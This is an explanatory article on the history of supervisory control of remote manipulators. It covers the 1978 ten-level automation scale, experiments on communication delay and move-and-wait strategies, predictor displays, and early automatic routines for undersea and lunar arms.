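# Supervisory control and the ten-level automation scale of 1978

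## What is supervisory control, and where did the ten-level scale come from?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, gives instructions, watches the work and steps in from time to time, while a computer controls the machine's moment-to-moment movements. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the idea in the 1960s for remotely operated mechanical arms. In 1978 one of those engineers, Thomas Sheridan, and his colleague William Verplank published a report on undersea work that included a ten-level scale of how a person and a computer can divide a decision. The scale later became a standard reference in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment.

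An operator on a ship might have to remove a nut from a bolt on the seabed using an arm on an unmanned vehicle, watching the arm on a television screen. The operator could steer every movement. On some research submersibles of the late 1950s and 1960s, such as Alvin, the operator used switches that opened a separate hydraulic valve for each independent motion of the arm and hand, according to MIT Sea Grant's *Telemanipulators for Underwater Tasks* (1976). With such controls, the operator usually could not tell how turning one joint would move the hand. To unscrew a nut, the operator would have to grip, turn, let go and turn back repeatedly, correcting the hand's position each time.

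The other way is to hand the whole subtask to a computer. *Superman*, a 1979 report by Brooks and Sheridan, describes a laboratory system that does this, which Thurston Brooks developed as Sheridan's master's student. The operator places the mechanical hand on a nut and presses a button. The computer then closes the jaws with a set force, gives the hand half a turn and pulls. If the resistance exceeds a limit the operator has chosen, the thread is still holding the nut, so the computer moves the hand back, opens the jaws and starts another turn. If the resistance is lower, the nut is free, and the computer stops and returns control to the operator. The program stores its positions relative to the hand's starting position, so it works for a nut in any orientation.

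### Direct control and supervisory control

Both methods use a teleoperator, a machine that a person controls from a distance. It has sensors, and actuators (motors and hydraulic cylinders) for moving about or handling things. Both methods also depend on a feedback loop, in which a command produces a movement, a sensor registers the result, and the next command corrects any remaining error. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew the simplest form of this loop as two boxes, a human operator and a controlled process. The operator reads displays and acts on the process with hands, feet or voice, which changes what the displays show next.

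In direct control, the operator's signals go straight to the remote arm and the sensor readings come straight back, so correction stops whenever the operator stops attending to it. Supervisory control puts a computer into this loop. In Brooks and Sheridan's arrangement, the operator's signals pass through a computer on the surface to a second computer at the machine, usually as a coded instruction that stands for many movements. The remote computer interprets the instruction, carries it out using its own sensors, and sends back only the information the operator needs to supervise.

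In 1978, Sheridan and his MIT colleagues defined supervisory control more narrowly than the everyday meaning of the words suggests. They described a hierarchy with two levels. On the lower level is a device with sensors, actuators and a computer, which can make decisions and control itself for short periods and under restricted conditions. On the upper level is a person who monitors the device remotely and intermittently operates it directly or reprograms it. The nut program fits the definition because it runs briefly, handles one kind of job and then gives control back. Because of the limits on time and conditions, a robot that chose its own tasks for a month would not fit. The definition also allows the supervisor to take direct control, so an operator who takes hold of the arm for a minute to free it from a cable is still exercising supervisory control.

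Brooks and Sheridan quote Sheridan's engineering reason for restricting the computer. Designers automate what they understand and can predict, and they hope that the human supervisor will deal with the rest. The word "hope" implies that nobody has shown in advance that the supervisor can.

The 1978 wording has the person monitoring the device remotely because it was written about teleoperators, but that element did not last. *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a later paper by Sheridan on space robots, treats supervisory control as mostly the same thing as telerobotics but adds that the subordinate machine need not be remote. By that reading, a person can supervise a machine in the same room, and distance is only what first made the method attractive.

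The change from one kind of control to the other is also more gradual than the two names suggest. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), an essay whose history runs to 1985, describes six stages. In the first, the operator works on the task by hand, and in the second, through displays and controls. In the third, a computer improves the information on the displays and also carries out commands "open loop", without checking the result and correcting for it. The fourth stage is the important one for the definition, because the computer can now close the loop itself, through artificial sensors and actuators, at least for short periods. It can also answer the operator's questions and run simulations. The fifth stage splits the computer's work between one machine near the person and another at the task, and in the sixth, one person supervises several processes at once. Brooks's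 nut program needs the fourth stage, because the computer must measure the resistance to its pull before choosing what to do next.

### The boss and the subordinate

The word "supervisory" compares the operator of a computer system to a boss in a workplace. Brooks and Sheridan credit the comparison to a 1967 proposal by William Ferrell and Sheridan for controlling machines in deep space, where long signal delays make steering by hand very slow. In their account, a boss plans what subordinates should do, teaches them how to do it, monitors their performance, corrects them when they fall short, and otherwise trusts them to carry on. The operator does the same with the computer. This trust saves effort because the operator does not have to guide every motion.

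The comparison covers communication in both directions. In Sheridan's description of telerobotics, the supervisor sends the machine goals, constraints, plans, contingencies, assumptions, suggestions and orders. The machine reports what it has accomplished and where it has met difficulties, and sends raw sensor data only when the supervisor asks for it. These exchanges carry much more information than a joystick signal, which explains why people who worked on teleoperators became interested in programming languages and display design. By 1984 Sheridan had extended the comparison to a whole organisation. He likened a computer that advises the operator to a policy or research staff, and one that passes on commands and coordinates the machines to a production or command staff.

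The analogy explains who does what well, but it is a less reliable guide to how far to trust the machine. An employee told to remove a nut knows what a nut is for and will notice if the spanner has slipped off. The nut program only tests force in one direction. If the jaws lost their grip and the hand came away empty, the resistance would be low, and the program would end just as it does when the nut is free. A supervisor watching the screen would see the difference at once. Monitoring therefore matters more with a program like this than the analogy suggests, and the 1978 restriction to short periods and limited conditions is a sensible response.

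### Teleoperation before 1960

Remote handling began well before anyone thought of adding a computer. By Sheridan's account, crude teleoperators for earth moving and construction existed before 1945. The modern kind came out of nuclear research, where technicians had to handle radioactive material inside sealed and shielded rooms called hot cells. Raymond Goertz designed a mechanical arm for this work in 1948 at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The operator stood outside the cell, looked in through leaded glass, and moved a handle. Metal tapes carried each motion to a matching arm on the other side of the wall. Engineers named this pair of arms a master-slave manipulator. The operator holds the master arm, and the remote slave arm copies its motion.

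Goertz's first design allowed seven independent motions and worked in both directions, so the operator could feel a push against the slave through the tapes. But the tapes and cables also kept the operator next to the wall of the cell. They were soon replaced by electrical and hydraulic servomechanisms, powered drives that keep correcting a position until it matches the commanded one. *1954 – ElectroMechanical Manipulator by Ray Goertz*, on the history site cyberneticzoo, traces the powered arm with a sense of touch to Goertz's 1952 paper in the journal *Nucleonics*. Goertz and his colleagues Robert Olsen and William Thompson applied for a patent on an electric manipulator in June 1955.

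Once the mechanical link was gone, engineers had to design a way to restore the sense of touch. MIT Sea Grant explained that in a force-reflecting manipulator, the slave follows the master until the slave's hand presses on an object. The master then pushes back on the operator's hand with a corresponding force. Only an electrical or electrohydraulic link joins the two arms, but to the operator it feels like direct mechanical contact. Closed-circuit television replaced the direct view. With both in place, the operator no longer needed a window and could sit any distance away.

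The Navy then began fitting remote arms to submarines, and offshore oil and cable-laying companies used them in place of divers, particularly as the work went deeper. The public learned what the arms could do in 1966, after the United States lost a hydrogen bomb in the sea off Palomares, Spain. The bomb lay on a slope at the edge of an undersea canyon with its parachute still attached, and the crewed submersible Alvin became entangled while marking it. In the account that Brooks and Sheridan reproduce, Alvin then stood back while CURV, a vehicle operated from the surface, made the attachments and raised the bomb.

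Undersea engineers, however, had adopted only part of the nuclear laboratories' technology. They had hardly used force-reflecting masters, probably because these were too large or awkward for a submersible's cabin. They had also concentrated on the mechanics of the arms and neglected the control methods already available. All these machines relied on direct control. A master-slave arm spares the operator from working out which joint to move, but the operator still has to make every movement. That was tolerable when only a wall or a few hundred metres of cable separated the operator from the arm. By the late 1950s engineers were considering work on the moon, and the signal delay gave them a reason to let the remote machine handle some of the control itself.

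### The report of 1978

In the mid to late 1960s, MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, in the Department of Mechanical Engineering, simulated control of an arm across the distance between the earth and the moon, and built what MIT Sea Grant called the first supervisory control manipulator. In a 1976 brief, MIT Sea Grant reported that experiments had shown the method worked, but hardly anyone had applied it outside the laboratory. The undersea market in particular had neglected the computer, even though computers had become much smaller and cheaper over the previous three years.

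The Office of Naval Research sponsored the next step, Sheridan's research at MIT on supervisory control for advanced undersea teleoperators, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, which was developing a supervisory-controlled arm for a free-swimming submersible. The center named Gerald Malecki as the official at that office. Malecki also monitored Brooks's experiments, and Brooks's acknowledgements list him in the office's Engineering Psychology Programs, so the sponsor was interested in the operator as well as the hardware.

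*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is a 188-page report on work that ran from 15 March 1977 to 14 June 1978 under Navy contract N00014-77-C-0256. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, which holds the report in its archive, dates it 15 July 1978. Verplank worked in the same MIT laboratory as Sheridan. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, he proposed laying a computer's prediction over slow video or sonar pictures so that a person could still steer a vehicle that had no cable.

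Sheridan and Verplank presented their report as a review of the factors that affect the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their arms and sensors. They began with the vehicles, work platforms and ways of analysing underwater tasks. A section on the relative roles of the human and the computer covered function allocation, which means deciding which functions people perform and which machines perform. They then examined how the control hardware, from sensors and communication links to propulsion and the operator's station, affects the person using it. They also reviewed the programming languages and algorithms then available for computer-aided manipulation, and what was known about how well people control remote arms. They ended with theoretical models of supervisory control, followed by a section on the research still to be done.

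The ten-level scale is one table in this review. It runs from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing the whole job, with suggestion, approval and veto in between. The abstract refers to a "degree of automation" but does not mention levels. The government's catalogue files the report under marine engineering and human factors engineering. Its fourteen keywords include "underwater vehicles", "manipulators" and "supervisory controls", but none for a scale of automation. In 1978 the table was an aid to thinking for people who had to design machines like the arm on the seabed.

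## Why does a communication delay make direct remote control so slow?

Someone who steers a distant arm by hand has to wait for each command to travel out and for a picture of the result to travel back. A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to travel the roughly 384,000 km to the Moon, so the shortest possible round trip is about 2.6 seconds. Real links were slower, and Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, put the round trip through a relay satellite at five to six seconds.

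Distances under water are tiny by comparison, but signals travel much more slowly. Seawater soon absorbs radio waves, so a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. If the vehicle is 3 km away, a command takes two seconds to reach it, and the first sign of a response takes another two to return. This four-second round trip is longer than the direct radio trip to the Moon and back.

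Pictures add further delay because a sound link transmits data slowly. Verplank assumed a coarse picture of 80,000 bits and a channel that carries 10,000 bits per second, so each picture takes eight seconds to send. At a distance of about 5,000 feet (1,500 metres), where sound takes one second each way, the whole loop from picture to response takes at least ten seconds, and at 3 km it takes at least twelve. An order to stop takes as long to arrive as any other command, so a person also has less time to veto a computer's action.

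### Why constant correction fails

A three-second delay adds much more than three seconds to a job if the operator keeps correcting in the usual way. Suppose the arm is 10 cm to the left of a bolt, and once a second the operator moves it by the gap shown on the screen. The first movement closes the gap, but the screen still shows the old picture, so the operator repeats the movement twice. When the first result appears, the arm is already 20 cm to the right of the bolt. The operator then brings it back, still guided by old pictures, and it ends up 40 cm to the left. The next swing takes it 70 cm to the right.

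When the operator moves the arm continuously at a speed proportional to the visible error, control theory gives a limit on how fast they can correct it. If K is the fraction of the error that the operator corrects per second, and D is the delay in seconds, the swings die out only when K × D is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With a three-second delay, K has to stay below roughly 0.5, so the operator can correct no more than about half of the visible error per second. With a 0.2-second delay, the limit is nearly 8, so the operator can correct quickly.

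*Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* explains that the delay makes every response late and also limits the closed loop's bandwidth, the range of speeds at which the loop can follow changes. A real-time tracking experiment with a human operator supported this analysis.

An operator can keep control by correcting very gently. Another way is the move-and-wait strategy, in which the operator makes a short movement, then waits until the delayed picture shows where the arm has ended up. Each movement is open loop, and the operator never corrects from an out-of-date picture, so growing swings never start. However, the arm stands still for most of the job.

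### The experiments of 1963 and 1965

Experiments at MIT showed that remote manipulation is possible despite a transmission delay. Some engineers had supposed it was not, according to McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long operators took to do a simple task with and without a delay. They used a very basic master-slave device, which avoided the complications of a full mechanical arm. Its slave had two parallel fingers that could move in two directions and close on an object. The operator could see the slave clearly and had to grasp a small block with it.

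The equipment delayed the operator's commands by 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds before they reached the slave. For the operator, this is the same as delaying the picture, because either way the operator sees the result of a movement late by the full delay. Completion times rose with the delay. Sheridan and Ferrell concluded that, under certain circumstances, they could predict completion times with a delay from measurements made without one.

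Ferrell studied the subject in his doctoral thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964), which Sheridan supervised, and in a 1965 paper of the same title. The paper covered both simple and complex tasks. Most operators adopted move-and-wait spontaneously, and they used it so consistently that Ferrell could accurately predict completion times from undelayed trials. Designers could therefore try out a task in an ordinary laboratory and estimate how long it would take on the Moon.

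The prediction depends on how many separate movements a task needs. Ferrell related this number to an index of difficulty, the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to the permitted error. With logarithms to base 2, moving 16 cm to within 1 cm has an index of 4, and halving the permitted error raises the index to 5. A logarithm makes sense because a long blind movement usually misses by more than a short one. If each movement leaves about a quarter of the distance, two movements reduce a 16 cm gap to 1 cm, and a third reduces it to a quarter of a centimetre. Each further movement reduces the error by a similar proportion but requires another wait. For positioning in one dimension, the number of movements Ferrell counted agreed with a simple statistical model.

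### Predicting the completion time

Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*, give the completion time in a form they take from an earlier review by Hokayem and Spong. With simpler symbols, it is:

T = R + Σ(Mᵢ + Wᵢ) + N(R + D) + G + D

T is the completion time, R is the operator's reaction time, Mᵢ is the duration of movement i, Wᵢ is the pause after it, N is the number of movements, G is the time for grasping and D is the delay. The term N(R + D) already includes the wait for feedback after each movement, so Wᵢ must mean any extra pause. The last D is presumably the wait to see whether the grasp has worked.

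Most of these terms would be there without a delay. If T₀ is the completion time without one, and N counts every wait for feedback including the last, the formula shortens, near enough, to:

T = T₀ + N(R + D)

A task might take 20 seconds without a delay and require eight waits. With a three-second delay and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, each wait lasts 3.2 seconds, so the eight waits add 25.6 seconds and bring the total to 45.6 seconds. Reaction time accounts for only 1.6 seconds of this. Because the operator reacts once per wait, that figure would be the same with a one-second or ten-second delay, so reaction time makes up a smaller share of the total as the delay grows.

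For the same task, the formula gives these times over the links described above:

| Link | Delay | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct radio to the Moon | 2.6 s | 42 s |
| Radio to the Moon through a relay satellite | 5.5 s | 66 s |
| Sound to a submersible 3 km away | 4 s | 54 s |
| The same submersible, with pictures that take 8 s to send | 12 s | 118 s |

Each wait adds the delay again, so an intricate task with many waits slows down far more than a simple one of the same length. With a three-second delay, a 20-second task would take 26.4 seconds if it had two waits and more than 71 seconds if it had sixteen.

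### A full arm with six degrees of freedom

Ferrell's device could only move in a plane and grasp. A practical arm has six degrees of freedom, so it can move its hand in three directions and turn it about three axes. Planning blind movements might be much harder with such an arm, so Black tested this with three students on an Argonne E-2, an electrically driven master-slave manipulator.

The students watched the slave arm on a television screen. Black produced the delay by threading one videotape through two recorders, the first recording the picture and the second playing it back. The heads were 26.25 inches apart and the tape moved at 7.5 inches per second, so the picture arrived 3.5 seconds late. Each student sat surrounded by black drapes and wore earphones playing white noise, so that nobody could judge the arm's movements from the whine of its motors or the sound of a falling block.

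The three tasks were stacking one block on another, moving a peg from one hole to another, and placing a plate with a hole in it over an upright peg. Each had an easy version and a precise one. For the peg and the plate, the hole was half an inch wider than the peg in the easy version and an eighth of an inch wider in the precise one. After four and a half hours of practice, each student did every version ten times with the delay and ten times without it, which made 360 trials in all. Black paid the students two dollars a session however long it took, which gave them a reason to work quickly and avoid errors that would mean repeating work.

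All the participants adopted move-and-wait without instruction, as did everyone in the preliminary trials. Their first movements were too large, but they overshot less with practice. They also moved the arm in several directions at once before each wait, instead of adjusting one direction at a time.

With the delay, the tasks took about ten times as long. Black called this factor a coincidence, and the formula shows why it is not a general rule. Making a six-second task ten times as long adds 54 seconds, or about 15 waits of roughly 3.7 seconds each. A different delay, or a task with fewer waits, would give another factor. More generally, average completion time rose linearly with the average number of waits, as Ferrell had found with the simpler device. Each wait added slightly more time than the delay itself. Black used only one delay, so the experiment tested the effect of the number of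 waits but not of the delay's length, which Sheridan and Ferrell had varied.

Black also timed three parts of each task: grasping the object, transporting it, and positioning it at the end. The delay increased the share of time spent on positioning and reduced the share spent on transport. The students crossed open space in a few large movements, but aligning a peg with a hole took many small ones, each followed by a wait.

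In the plate-positioning task, the size of the hole made little difference to the time without the delay, but the smaller hole took significantly longer with it. In the peg task, the size of the hole clearly mattered without the delay, but its effect with the delay was statistically weak, partly because the students differed in how they responded to it. Black suspected that the flat television picture was a cause, since the students often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it in both versions. The evidence that the delay slows precise work most is therefore stronger for positioning as a whole than for the exact effect of a tighter fit.

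When there was no delay, the students had learned to judge depth by moving the object quickly back and forth around its final position until it looked right. The delay also made this impossible, because each movement took 3.5 seconds to appear.

Waiting was difficult because a master-slave arm copies every movement of the operator's hand, even unintended ones. The students had to hold the master still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and their breathing alone could shift it enough to spoil a fine alignment. Black recommended a brake to lock the master during each wait, and thought the brake would become more important as delays grew longer.

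### When do operators start to wait?

Later experiments differ on how long a delay must be before it changes an operator's behaviour. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, many participants adopted move-and-wait at delays of 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* puts the threshold at about 1.5 seconds for people guiding a robot along a path.

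The stability limit helps explain how both can be right. A person who moves slowly can keep correcting continuously despite a delay that would be too long for a faster operator. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) describes this kind of adjustment in people driving a mobile robot. Their speed and accuracy both first dropped significantly when the delay rose from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

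When people in the path-following experiment could take as long as they liked, they paused at delays beyond 1.5 seconds, which took more time but preserved their accuracy. The researchers then set a pace and a 90-second time limit, so people could no longer pause freely. Their errors kept growing as the delay increased beyond 1.5 seconds, and some could not finish in time.

### Delayed force on the operator's hand

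Black had turned off the E-2's force feedback, and the students missed it. They sometimes pressed the slave's jaws so hard against the table that it could no longer move sideways, and they could waste several cycles of moving and waiting before they noticed. Letting the master push back on the operator's hand again would address this, but with a delay it can make the arm uncontrollable.

Suppose the round trip takes three seconds and the slave touches a wall. The operator feels nothing for a second and a half and keeps pushing. Then the master pushes the operator's hand back. The hand's position is also the command, so the slave retreats a second and a half later, although the operator never decided to withdraw it. The force on the master stops only after a further delay. By then the operator is pushing against it, so when it stops, the hand jumps forward and sends the slave into the wall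 again.

Move-and-wait works with a delayed picture because the operator can look at an old picture and choose not to act. It does not work with delayed force feedback, which pushes the operator's hand and so changes the command whether the operator wants it to or not. Sheridan notes that both theory and experiment had shown that continuous force feedback fails when it goes to the hand operating the control.

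The operator can still receive some of the force information. Black suggested displaying the force on a screen, where it could warn the operator without moving the master. Sheridan thought the master might still push back briefly when the slave met an unexpected or very large force. During the push, the system would have to reduce or cut off the operator's commands to the slave, and then return the master to where it was before the push.

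### Predicting the result

To work around the delay, a predictor display shows the operator a computer's estimate of the result before the real picture arrives. The computer is beside the operator and uses a model of how the remote machine responds to commands. It draws a symbol over the delayed picture that moves as soon as the operator gives a command. Engineers first used such displays for submarines. NASA considered them for driving unmanned vehicles on the Moon, but sent astronauts instead.

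For a remote arm, the symbol can be a stick figure of the arm in its predicted position. Sheridan explained that operators can then be more confident about a movement before they stop to check it, which saves several cycles of moving and waiting. In the formula, the display reduces N but leaves D unchanged.

Verplank tested the predictor on a simulated submersible with no cable. An operator used a joystick to guide it along two straight ridges on a computer-generated seabed. Sound took one second to travel each way, and a new picture appeared every eight seconds. Without the predictor, the operator could follow a ridge only extremely slowly, and needed about five minutes and 40 pictures to cover one ridge, half of the course. With the predictor, the vehicle moved almost continuously and completed the whole course in three minutes and 23 pictures. Verplank concluded that manual control was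 not feasible under these conditions without an aid of this kind.

In McCandlish's earlier simulation at MIT, by contrast, infrequent images did not seem to impair operators who had to put a block in a hole. But their view was fixed, whereas Verplank's camera moved with the vehicle, so every new picture showed the seabed from a different place.

Operators still used move-and-wait at times, even with the predictor. Verplank unexpectedly found that they did better when the vehicle sent a picture only on request. With regular pictures, an operator might expect the next one to show the result of a short movement, but the camera had taken that picture before the movement. With pictures on request, the operator could finish a movement, ask for a picture and wait ten seconds for it. Operators took about as long to complete the course as with regular pictures, but used only a third to a half as many.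 Verplank preferred pictures on request for precise positioning in calm conditions, and regular pictures for less precise navigation.

Verplank called these results preliminary at best. The simulated vehicle responded to commands very simply, and there was no current to push it off course. Currents matter because a predictor calculates the vehicle's position from the commands sent to it. With only pictures to correct it, the prediction in Verplank's example has to cover 10 to 18 seconds. If an unexpected current carries the vehicle at a quarter of a metre per second, the symbol will be wrong by 2.5 to 4.5 metres. Verplank suggested estimating the current from the mismatch between predicted and measured positions. Sound beacons could also report the vehicle's position without the delay of sending a whole picture, which would reduce the prediction to about two seconds.

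Objects that the operator does not control are harder to predict. Sheridan suggested that the operator could mark such an object in several successive pictures so that the computer could project its movement forward. This works for something that drifts steadily, but not for a fish or a loose cable that suddenly changes direction. Similarly, a model of the arm's movement can show where the hand will go, but not whether a rusted nut will turn. The operator has to wait for the delayed picture to find out, unless a computer at the machine takes over the subtask and tests the nut using sensors there.

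## What did the first experiments with a human supervisor show?

In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer at the remote machine for work on the Moon and beyond. They wanted it to cope with the communication delay and with surroundings the operator could not observe directly. The computer would make limited decisions of its own while a person supervised it from home base.

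Whitney's doctoral thesis, *State Space Models of Remote Manipulation Tasks* (1968), which Sheridan supervised, describes how the idea grew. At first, the small remote computer was meant to respond to emergencies with simple reflexes, or to interpret and condense sensor data. Later, it was meant to carry out whole commands and report whether they succeeded.

The computer did not have to be very capable, because a person was there to help. At MIT, Ernst had already connected a mechanical arm with touch sensors to a computer that could stack blocks, put them in a box, and search for the box if someone moved it. His programs did not allow for an operator to step in. Whitney argued that a fully automatic machine of this kind would need either a program for every contingency or a great deal of intelligence, while a supervised one would need less.

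### One delay for each subtask

Under direct control, the operator has to wait out a transmission delay for every correction. With a computer at the arm, the operator sends one instruction to put a peg in a hole. The computer lowers the peg, and if a touch sensor detects the rim of the hole, the computer shifts the peg and tries again. These signals travel only between the sensor, the computer and the motors, so the operator waits just once for the instruction to go out and the report to come back, however many corrections the computer makes.

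This does not guarantee a faster job, because the computer may work more slowly than a person. Direct control takes roughly T₀ + N(R + D), the time without a delay plus a reaction and a delay for each of N waits. If the job takes C seconds without a delay when the computer helps, and the operator then waits only k times, supervisory control is faster when:

C − T₀ < (N − k)(R + D)

The left side is the extra time the computer needs, and the right side is the waiting time it saves. With a three-second delay, the 20-second task with eight waits took 45.6 seconds. If a computer needed 30 seconds for the same work but the operator waited only twice, the total would be 36.4 seconds. Without a delay, the operator working alone would finish nearly ten seconds sooner than with the computer.

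### McCandlish's simulated arm

McCandlish had already tried the method by June 1966, when he submitted his master's thesis on it at MIT. He simulated the arm on a PDP-1 computer, whose screen showed a block, a pair of fingers, and the ground with a narrow hole in it. The participant had to put the block in the hole, using two knobs to set the fingers' horizontal and vertical speeds and switches to open and close them. A run failed if the fingers crushed the block or touched the ground, or if the block hit the ground too hard or toppled over.

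The participant could also press a switch to start one of three automatic routines:

- Grasp and lift used touch sensors inside the fingers. It shifted the hand sideways until both fingers could grip the block, then raised it.
- Lower and search set the block on the ground, recorded its height, lifted it, moved it a step to the right and lowered it again. It repeated this until the block came to rest lower than before, which meant that it had found the hole.
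- Lower and release brought the block down until a load sensor registered the ground, then opened the fingers.

While a routine ran, the program ignored the knobs, but the participant could switch the routine off at any time. Between routines, the participant had to steer. For example, the search only moved to the right, so the participant first had to bring the block to the left of the hole.

McCandlish deliberately made the task hard. The hole was only 0.07 inches wider than the block. Once the fingers held the block, it took 8.5 seconds to make about two-thirds of any change in speed. With an added delay of 12.8 seconds, direct control took so much effort that visitors applauded one participant for finishing a run.

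Two engineering students, David Barber and Khushroo Captain, tested the routines. McCandlish asked them to use as few commands as they could and to avoid errors. He counted commands, meaning changes to the knobs and switches, as a measure of how much attention the task took. These are the averages over 10 to 16 successful runs in each condition:

| Delay | Routines | Barber | Captain |
|---|---|---|---|
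| None | None | 90 s, 20.0 commands | 91 s, 22.0 commands |
| None | Last two | 104 s, 18.2 commands | 105 s, 18.4 commands |
| None | All three | 140 s, 18.7 commands | 129 s, 17.1 commands |
| 12.8 s | None | 260 s, 32.2 commands; later 210 s, 30.3 commands | 230 s, 24.2 commands |
| 12.8 s | Last two | 236 s, 27.1 commands | 228 s, 18.4 commands |
| 12.8 s | All three | 207 s, 20.5 commands | 286 s, 16.4 commands |

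With the long delay, the three routines cut the number of commands by about a third for both men. Much of Barber's saving came at the start of the task, when he needed about 10 commands to grasp and lift the block with the routine and 16 without it.

The routines did not reliably save time. With the delay, Barber was about as fast using all three routines as in his later direct runs, and Captain was almost a minute slower. Without the delay, the routines made the job take about 50% longer. They stopped everything before each step, and the sluggish block could drift well out of position as it slowed.

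The inequality helps to explain Barber's result. The delay added about 120 seconds to his later direct runs and 68 seconds to his runs with the routines, or about nine and five waits of 13 seconds each. Making four fewer waits saved about 52 seconds, but using the routines added about 49. The delay added 140 seconds to Captain's runs without the routines and 158 to his runs with them, so he seems to have waited as often with the routines as without them, although he gave fewer commands.

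McCandlish saw that the participants still waited for confirmation. They also wanted an occasional picture while a routine was running, to make sure it was working correctly and not wasting time. A remote computer therefore removes the waits within a subtask only if the operator trusts it enough to stop checking.

Both men said the routines were very useful with the long delay, and both appeared less strained. Barber objected when he had to go back to direct control. Neither found the routines useful without a delay, and the extra time irritated them. McCandlish concluded that supervisory control has some advantages when a task is difficult to control directly, and that it reduces the demands on the operator's perception more than it shortens the job. Supervisory control also took more training, partly because the participants still had to judge distances and times, though less precisely.

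The test was small and measured speed poorly, since McCandlish had told the participants not to aim for the shortest time. Practice also made Barber's direct runs with the delay 50 seconds faster the second time, so comparing the routines only with his first attempt would have made them look much better than they were.

Whitney later wrote that the routines relaxed the operators so much that they made more errors than under direct control. McCandlish suspected some carelessness, but his counts do not establish it. With the delay and all the routines, Barber had five failed runs while completing ten. Without the routines, he had four failures the first time and ten the second. Captain had six failures both with and without the routines, and McCandlish found no statistically significant difference.

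### From choosing steps to stating a goal

McCandlish's participants chose every routine and decided when to start it. Other members of the laboratory designed languages in which the operator could describe longer jobs. According to Whitney, Rarich wrote one that the computer could accept while the work was going on, with a display of the touch sensors and reports of success or failure. Barber wrote another, closer to the programming language FORTRAN, in which the next step could depend on what the machine encountered. Nobody had tested either language extensively by 1968.

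Whitney wanted the operator to state only the result, such as "Put the wrench on the shelf", and leave the computer to find the steps. His program represented the work site as a set of states, each a possible arrangement of the objects and the manipulator's jaws. An elementary command, such as moving the jaws one unit to the left or opening them, changed one state into another. The program then planned by finding the shortest path from the present state to the one the operator wanted.

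The cost of a command could stand for time, fuel or risk, and it could vary from place to place. Suppose the direct route to the shelf takes four moves. Two of them pass close to a fragile pipe and cost 5 each, and the other two cost 1 each, for a total of 12. A detour of seven moves costing 1 each totals 7, so the computer chooses the detour although it is longer. The computer can then show this path to the operator for approval as a work plan.

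A large computer near the operator would do the planning, and a small one at the arm would carry out the plan and compare the touch readings with those expected. If the readings didn't match, the operator could offer a different goal or take over by hand. One instruction could then cover a whole task, if the model of the site was right. Whitney assumed a site much simpler than a wreck on the seabed, limited in size and complexity, with objects designed for the manipulator to grasp.

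The work reached artificial intelligence researchers in 1969, when Sheridan and Ferrell presented *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators* at the field's international joint conference. Whitney's paper at the same conference compared planning to theorem proving, in which the computer tries to prove or disprove that a task is possible. An operator could therefore learn that a command was impossible before the arm moved.

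### Three levels at the Stanford Research Institute

In California, Hill and Bliss described a system that let the operator choose how much to delegate (*Tactile Perception Studies Related to Teleoperator Systems*, 1971). They used a real mechanical arm with seven joints and touch sensors on its hand. One small computer served as both the operator's station and the remote station, and passed signals between the two with an adjustable delay.

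At the manual level, the operator moved the arm with knobs or with a brace that measured the angles of the operator's own arm. At the automatic level, the operator typed two characters, one for a test and one for an action. For instance, the pair T and O opened the jaws if the thumb sensor was touching something. Six tests and seventeen actions gave 102 possible instructions. At the programmed level, the operator typed the name of a stored program, and the remote station carried out the program's whole list of tests and actions.

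Even a short list could reduce waiting. Hill and Bliss gave the example of telling the arm to stop and open its jaws when the fingertip sensor touches an object. Sending the test and the two actions together incurs the delay once instead of three times. An operator controlling the arm by hand could easily knock the object away because of the delay.

They tested the programmed level on the task of removing a nut. The operator first moved the arm by hand to the place where it should drop the nut, then to a point an inch or two behind the nut, and saved each position. After grasping the nut, the operator started the program. Like Brooks's later program, it alternated turning and pulling, but it tested whether the nut was free by checking whether the arm could reach the second position. The arm then carried the nut to the container and dropped it.

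Hill did the job with and without the program, both with no delay and with a delay of 2.6 seconds (which the report rounds to three), twice in each condition. The job was faster with the program whether or not there was a delay, and more than five times as fast when there was one. These times include saving the positions but not writing the program's 116 instructions, so an operator with many nuts to remove would gain the most.

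The only operator had helped to design the system and did each condition twice, so the results cannot show how much other operators would gain. The difference from McCandlish's result still makes sense. The nut needed five or six turns, and for most of them a manual operator had to open the jaws, turn the wrist back and find the grip again, waiting at every stage. The program removed all of these waits. McCandlish's participants grasped, searched and released only once in each run, so his slow routines had fewer waits to remove.

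The system let a person supervise it at three levels, seven years before Sheridan and Verplank's table. The levels differed only in how much work one instruction covered, from a single movement to a complete program. The person decided what to do at all three levels, and the computer never proposed an action for the person to approve or veto, unlike in the middle levels of the 1978 scale.

### Reacting faster than a person can

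Sheridan credits his 1967 paper with Ferrell with showing that supervisory control helps even without a communication delay when the machine must react faster than a distant operator can, to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object.

A person takes about 0.2 seconds to respond to something on a screen. An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 4 centimetres in that time, enough to bend a bracket or break a glass tube. Hill and Bliss's remote station could test its sensors 60 times a second, and the same arm moves about 3 millimetres between tests. A falling object drops about 20 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, but little more than a millimetre in a sixtieth of a second. The computer can therefore begin to respond before the operator has noticed anything, although a sensor has to be in the right place and the motors still need time to stop the arm or tighten the grip.

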